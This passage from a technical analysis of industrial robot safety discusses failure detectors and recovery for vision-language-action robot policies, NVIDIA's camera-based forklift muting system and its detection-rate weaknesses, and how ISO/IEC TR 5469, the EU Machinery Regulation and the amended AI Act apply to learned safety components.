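The first premise wrongly equates danger with task failure. The labels used to train SAFE record whether the robot finished its job. If a robot hits a worker's arm and then places the bracket correctly, the run counts as a success, so such labels don't train the detector to flag the collision.

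An alarm can trigger a stop, but it may come too late. Sentinel took 9.6 seconds on average to raise an alarm in the chair test, while the bracket cell stops within 0.3 seconds of someone breaking the light curtain. Like the attention-based filter KNOWS, SAFE may also miss the error when the policy mistakes one object for another, because SAFE relies on the policy's own features.

On the third premise, calibration limits how often a failure detector stops the machine needlessly, whereas an interlock's dangerous failure rate measures how often it fails to stop the machine when someone needs it to. A low rate of one error does not imply a low rate of the other.

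An interlock doesn't detect a wrong object or a poor grasp, which is a good reason to add a detector alongside it. *Body and Soul* (2026) estimates that 24% of the failures it analysed involved the robot choosing the wrong target. But a policy can move smoothly and consistently towards the wrong object, and Gupta concedes that no monitor of the actions alone can detect this. A vision-language model has a better chance if it recognises the object.

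Some poor grasps are also easy to detect. The old bracket program confirmed the grip before moving on, and a sensor that measures the gripper's opening can still do that when a VLA controls the robot. Degraded camera images are a separate problem, and NVIDIA has a monitor for them.

### After the alarm

The backup controller must first bring the robot to a safe state, which may not be a standstill. The robot can then wait for a person, restart the task or try to recover.

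Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested recovery by saving the simulator's state throughout each run and restarting from the same points with different responses. Their script paused the arm, in some cases lowered it and opened the gripper, then retracted the arm and returned control to the policy. They counted a failed run as recoverable if, from at least one saved point, a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. For OpenVLA-OFT, 14 of 66 failed runs were recoverable if the policy carried on without the script, and 33 were recoverable with it. For π0.5, 25 of 55 were recoverable either way. For a weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, the script reduced the number from 51 to 41 of 87.

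Among the 14 runs that were recoverable without the script, the last good opportunity typically came a fifth of the way through the time allowed. In more than half of the runs where the researchers could compare the alarm's timing with that point, the alarm came later. Using the script instead of a full reset made false alarms much less harmful, but still wasn't clearly better than never intervening.

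Several other recovery methods leave the policy unchanged. The method in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) retraces the arm's recent motion and then lets the policy try again. This can undo a bad approach, but it won't pick up a dropped bracket. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) guides the robot towards a situation that resembles its training. In 90 trials on a real robot, researchers shifted the gripper or the target object, and the robot then completed the task 61% of the time.

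Predicting a failure early doesn't guarantee a useful response. *Body and Soul* cites work by Soddy and colleagues, who predicted a VLA's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved success. A detector is also more useful if it identifies the type of failure, since a missed grasp and a wrong object need different responses. The detector in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) identified the type correctly in about 54% of cases on familiar real-robot tasks but only about 22% on new tasks, where guessing would give 20%.

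A physical measurement can make retries safer. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a grasping system that retries only if the gripper is empty, and otherwise stops or requests clarification. In *CarryOn* (2026), a recovery program suspends the VLA, grasps the object again and checks the gripper's width after lifting. If recovery fails, the program moves the arm back, opens the gripper and requests that the VLA resume. Opening the gripper is reasonable when it might be holding a bracket but could be dangerous with an open can of solvent, so an integrator has to decide for each object whether the robot may let go.

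The integrator should also limit retries, so that a robot doesn't repeat a damaging movement until the time limit expires. Opening the gate ends any recovery attempt, and the arm moves again only after the usual reset and start command.

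## Learned components inside safety functions, and the rules on them

In the bracket cell, the VLA moves the brackets, and the gate switch protects the worker by stopping the arm when the gate opens, whatever the VLA is doing. This is *conventional protection* around a learned task controller. Some firms now want a neural network to provide part of the protection, for example by detecting people. With this *learned protection*, the machine may not stop for a person if the network makes an error.

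Suppliers may advertise either design as a safe AI robot, but a builder needs very different evidence for each. If the protection is learned, the builder has to show how often the network is wrong.

### Scanners that stop for cargo

A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam, so, like a light curtain, it can't distinguish a person from a pallet. This hardly matters at the bracket cell, where few things apart from people cross the boundary. It is a much bigger problem for a driverless forklift that loads trailers, because walls and cargo are always close to it. According to the chip-maker NVIDIA, onboard sensors misclassify the walls and cargo as obstacles, so the forklift moves very slowly or stops.

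The usual remedy for unnecessary stops is *muting*, the temporary automatic suspension of a safety function. On a conventional pallet line, extra sensors detect a pallet of the expected size and mute the light curtain for the few seconds it takes to pass. The forklift would need muting for as long as it is in the trailer, which is acceptable only if nobody is near it. Switches and beams can't easily confirm that nobody is there in an open loading area, so NVIDIA uses cameras and AI.

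### How the trailer-loading system works

NVIDIA launched a set of robot-safety products called Halos for Robotics on 22 June 2026, according to Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*. NVIDIA uses automated trailer loading as its worked example:

1. Cameras on the building film the loading area. AI software detects people and forklifts, tracks them, and turns the tracks into events, such as a person entering a marked region or the forklift crossing a virtual tripwire at the trailer's entrance.
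2. A monitor checks the images for blocked cameras, lost connections and conditions unlike those in the training data, such as dimmed lights.
3. Another program combines the events from several cameras. It passes on only those above a confidence threshold and discards any that arrive late.
4. A state machine decides what to do. If the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area has no people in it, the state machine mutes the forklift's onboard protection. It restores the protection when a person enters the area or the monitor reports a problem.

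The state machine runs on a "safety island", a part of the chip with its own power, clocks and inputs, isolated from the processors that run the AI. It is small enough for a model checker to examine every case. An engineer could prove

$$\text{muted} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no person reported},$$

but the worker's safety depends on

$$\text{muted} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no person present}.$$

The difference between the two statements is the accuracy of the tracking software, which runs outside the safety island and cannot be model-checked in the same way.

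### A missed person in normal-looking images

Suppose a worker crouches behind some boxes in good light, and the tracking software doesn't detect them, so it generates no entry event. The monitor raises no alarm, because the cameras work and the scene resembles the training data. The state machine therefore keeps the forklift's own scanner muted, as its rules require. The scanner might have detected the worker's legs, but because it stays muted, the single missed detection defeats both layers of protection.

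Most misses would not injure anyone, because the forklift is inside the trailer while its protection is muted, and the protection should return when the forklift crosses the tripwire on the way out. The main danger is to someone who follows the forklift in, where there is little room to get out of the way. Someone might also walk through the loading area into the trailer before the forklift arrives. The system could then treat the area as clear, because they would no longer be in the marked region. NVIDIA's description doesn't explain how the system would handle this.

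As a rough estimate, suppose someone walks into danger once an hour while the protection is muted, and the tracking software misses one in 10,000 of these entries. That leaves $10^{-4}$ unprotected entries an hour, 100 times the upper limit for PL d. To meet that limit of $10^{-6}$, the software could miss no more than one entry in a million. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 million entries without a miss.

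Someone entering the area appears in many images, possibly from several cameras, so missing them in one image matters little. But a worker behind a stack of boxes may be hidden in hundreds of images in a row, so a builder can't treat each image as an independent chance of detection.

A high confidence threshold is cautious when the system is deciding whether an area is clear, but it makes the system ignore uncertain sightings when it is deciding whether a person has entered. Discarding late events could also make it miss someone entering. NVIDIA lets developers customise both rules. It is safer to mute only while fresh evidence shows that the area is empty, and to assume a person is present when the evidence is uncertain or missing.

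An integrator has other ways to limit the harm from a missed person:

- The system could keep part of the scanner's field active in the direction of travel and limit the forklift's speed while the rest is muted.
- The site could fence the loading area and permit muting only while a switch shows that the gate is closed and after someone has checked the trailer. Workers would lose their free passage, but the protection would no longer depend on the network.
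- The cameras could add stops to those of the onboard scanner without ever muting it. A missed person would then leave the old protection in place, though the forklift would still crawl.

The last option gives up the speed gain that made the AI attractive. A learned safety component is much easier to justify when it can only add stops than when it can switch off a working scanner.

### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

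NVIDIA describes the trailer-loading example as "a safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland", a German testing and certification company. A safety concept is a plan that specifies which functions protect people and how the system should respond to faults. Inspecting the plan can reveal a missing fallback, but it doesn't measure how often the finished system fails to detect people in a particular warehouse.

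NVIDIA also claims the system gives "more reliable safety coverage" than onboard sensors alone. It publishes no comparison to support this, no figure for how often the system fails to detect people, and no performance level for the complete muting function. The safety island is "SIL 3 capable", a demanding level in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. That rating applies to the hardware that runs the state machine and does not limit errors in the events the state machine receives.

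No outside test of the system's detection rate appears to be public. NVIDIA's own accredited inspection laboratory checks whether customers have integrated NVIDIA products correctly. Customers then take the laboratory's certificate to an outside certifier, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, to get the complete machine approved. This could avoid repeated work on the shared platform, but NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result, so the outside certifier needs to do its own examination of the evidence on how often the system misses people.

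Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building NVIDIA's hardware and software into its own system for detecting people. Agility's customers include Amazon, GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian factories, according to Dotson. Detection matters more for a humanoid than for a fenced arm, because a humanoid may fall on the person it has detected if its power is cut. The standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. Agility plans to have its software inspected in NVIDIA's laboratory before seeking third-party certification, so its use of NVIDIA's platform isn't yet evidence that the detection works well enough.

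### Technical guidance on AI and safety functions

The main international guidance is a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers three ways AI can relate to a safety function and gives an example of how to classify them. Engineers can use AI inside the function, as in the trailer-loading system. They can use conventional safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment, as in the bracket cell. They can also use AI to help design a safety function, for instance to draft code for the gate controller.

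| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
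| D | Outside the safety function, and segregated well enough to have no effect on it |

NVIDIA's tracking software would probably be at level A1, because its output can mute or restore the protection without human involvement. The VLA in the bracket cell fits level C better than level D, even though no command from it can delay the stop. The report's example of level C is AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system, and a VLA does this if its failures send workers into the cell 50 times a day instead of five.

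ISO/IEC also sorts AI technology into classes. A technology is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional-safety standards. A small model of a well-understood physical process could plausibly qualify, but qualifying is much harder for a large network that nobody can fully explain. According to the report, training can overemphasise common data and overlook rare but critical conditions. A worker crouching behind boxes could be one such condition.

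According to the report, mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it. NVIDIA lists the report among the "rigorous standards" that Agility's software has to meet, but it is a technical report, which offers information and sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail.

A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on AI within safety functions, conventional protection around AI, and the use of AI in development. Part 3 will contain examples, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In June NVIDIA, which says it has a leading role in the work, still called the specification "upcoming".

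ISO 10218:2025 doesn't appear to add a method for showing that a trained network reaches the performance level a safety function needs, so a builder who wants to use one has to find a method elsewhere. *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, 2026) proposes a single safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that combines ethics, system safety and the assurance of the AI itself.

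### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks, meet the safety requirements in Annex III and declare that they have done so. For most machines, including an ordinary robot cell, they can do this assessment themselves.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets stricter rules for systems that carry out safety functions "using machine learning approaches" and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised, must assess them. It may examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit. This requirement applies to safety components sold separately and to systems that a manufacturer builds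 into its own machine. The preamble gives the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data as reasons for the stricter treatment.

Annex III also sets requirements for the control systems of self-evolving machines that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. A policy that plans half a second of movement at a time could communicate little beyond its subtask text.

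Other requirements apply to every control system, with or without AI. Errors in the system's logic or the loss of a network connection must not lead to hazardous situations. Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command. A builder who mutes a forklift's scanner would therefore have to show that the cameras and the scanner together still provide effective protection.

### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

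The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for "high-risk" AI, including AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Machinery makers would have had to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Since 27 July 2026, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

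The German occupational-safety body KAN reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the amendment was presented at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the stated aim was to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them. EUROGIP adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

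Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the change leaves workers in a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's technical standards during the transition, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

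The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other products to 2 August 2028, so the date alone doesn't put machinery at a disadvantage. The Machinery Regulation's requirements, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems, will apply long before then. The criticism is stronger when it concerns the Commission's task, because machinery will have less protection than other products if the Commission writes weak requirements or misses the deadline.

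### A frozen policy inside a conventional interlock

To test these rules on the bracket cell, suppose its VLA controls only the task and is *frozen*, meaning that its weights don't change while it works. The gate switch and the safety controller still protect the worker.

The Machinery Regulation does not require outside assessment of this VLA. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves to fulfil a protective measure, and moving brackets does not do that. Outside assessment is required only for learning systems that ensure safety functions, so it makes no difference here whether the VLA is frozen. The manufacturer can assess the cell itself, but still has to show that the VLA's errors don't create hazardous situations. The interlock and the fence are the obvious evidence.

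The AI Act's definition of a safety component is wider. As amended by the European Union in 2026, it includes a component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", even if protection isn't its purpose. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety. In the fenced cell, a failure of the VLA usually means a dropped bracket, so the VLA is probably not a safety component. That might change if it could pick up solvent or throw a part over the fence. The definition also doesn't specify whether an assessor should count the interlock's protection.

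Under the relevant part of the AI Act, a safety component is high-risk only if EU law also requires a third-party assessment of the product. EU law doesn't require one for the bracket cell, so the VLA would not be high-risk even as a safety component.

A driverless wheel loader is a harder case because a mistake by a VLA controlling it near people could kill someone, so the VLA could well be a safety component under the AI Act. But wheel loaders are not on the Machinery Regulation's list of machines that need outside assessment, and a VLA that only digs and loads doesn't ensure a safety function. On this reading, the VLA would not be high-risk either, and the new requirements due in 2028 would not cover it. The general requirements in the Machinery Regulation's Annex III would still apply, but the manufacturer would assess compliance itself.

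Updates don't necessarily change this. The European Union treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A planned retraining of the VLA would not count, but the manufacturer's original risk assessment must cover foreseen updates.

### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

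Freezing matters much more for a network that detects people, because detecting them is part of a safety function. The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and the term has two plausible readings.

On the narrow reading, a system is self-evolving only if its behaviour can change after it leaves the factory. The preamble to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 supports this reading, because it exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving". The term "self-evolving" would also add little if it covered every trained network, because the phrase "using machine learning approaches" already covers them.

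The broad reading includes any system whose behaviour came from training. The same exemption covers only software "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which describes a neural network poorly. Two of the reasons for requiring outside assessment, opacity and dependence on data, also apply fully to a frozen network.

The narrow reading is closer to the wording but serves the purpose badly. A network that keeps learning can drift from the behaviour that engineers tested. Freezing it prevents that drift but doesn't make it any better at detecting a worker behind a stack of boxes.

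On the narrow reading, the assessment of a frozen person detector would depend on how it is sold. A detector sold separately belongs to the category of protective devices that detect people. Its manufacturer can assess it without a notified body only by following harmonised standards (standards the EU has officially recognised) that cover all the relevant requirements. In August 2026 EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation, so such a detector would probably need outside assessment anyway.

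If a robot maker instead builds the same frozen detector into its own machine, that category doesn't seem to apply, because the regulation defines a safety component as something sold independently. The robot maker could then do its own assessment of the whole machine, even though the detector would miss people just as often.

The European Commission could close this gap without a new law. It has the power to amend the list of products that need stricter assessment, and could add frozen networks that carry out safety functions. Uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology is one of the grounds for adding a product.

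### Records after an accident

After an accident like the one Ståhl and Romani imagine, an investigator would need to know what the cameras recorded and what the network made of it. Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation contains two duties to keep records:

- **Safety software.** The control system must be able to keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine's sale or first use. The log must cover five years from each upload.
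- **Safety decisions.** For self-evolving machines with varying levels of autonomy, the control system must be able to record data on how software-based safety systems reach their decisions. The data must be kept for one year.

In the case of the missed colleague, the record of decisions would be more useful, because investigators could use it to tell whether the network failed to detect the colleague or the brake failed to respond. But on the narrow reading of "self-evolving", that record would not be required for a forklift with a frozen network.

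Both kinds of record exist "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation does not give the driver or a workers' safety representative, the people Ståhl and Romani have in mind, a right to see the records. A firm that buys such a forklift could ask for access in the purchase contract.

Neither duty clearly covers the frozen VLA in the bracket cell, because the VLA is not safety software and makes no safety decisions. If the arm pushes a bracket into a closed clamp, the investigator needs the images, the subtask, the commanded actions and the exact model version. The site has to arrange for those records itself, and if the model runs in the cloud, the site has to get the provider to keep them too.
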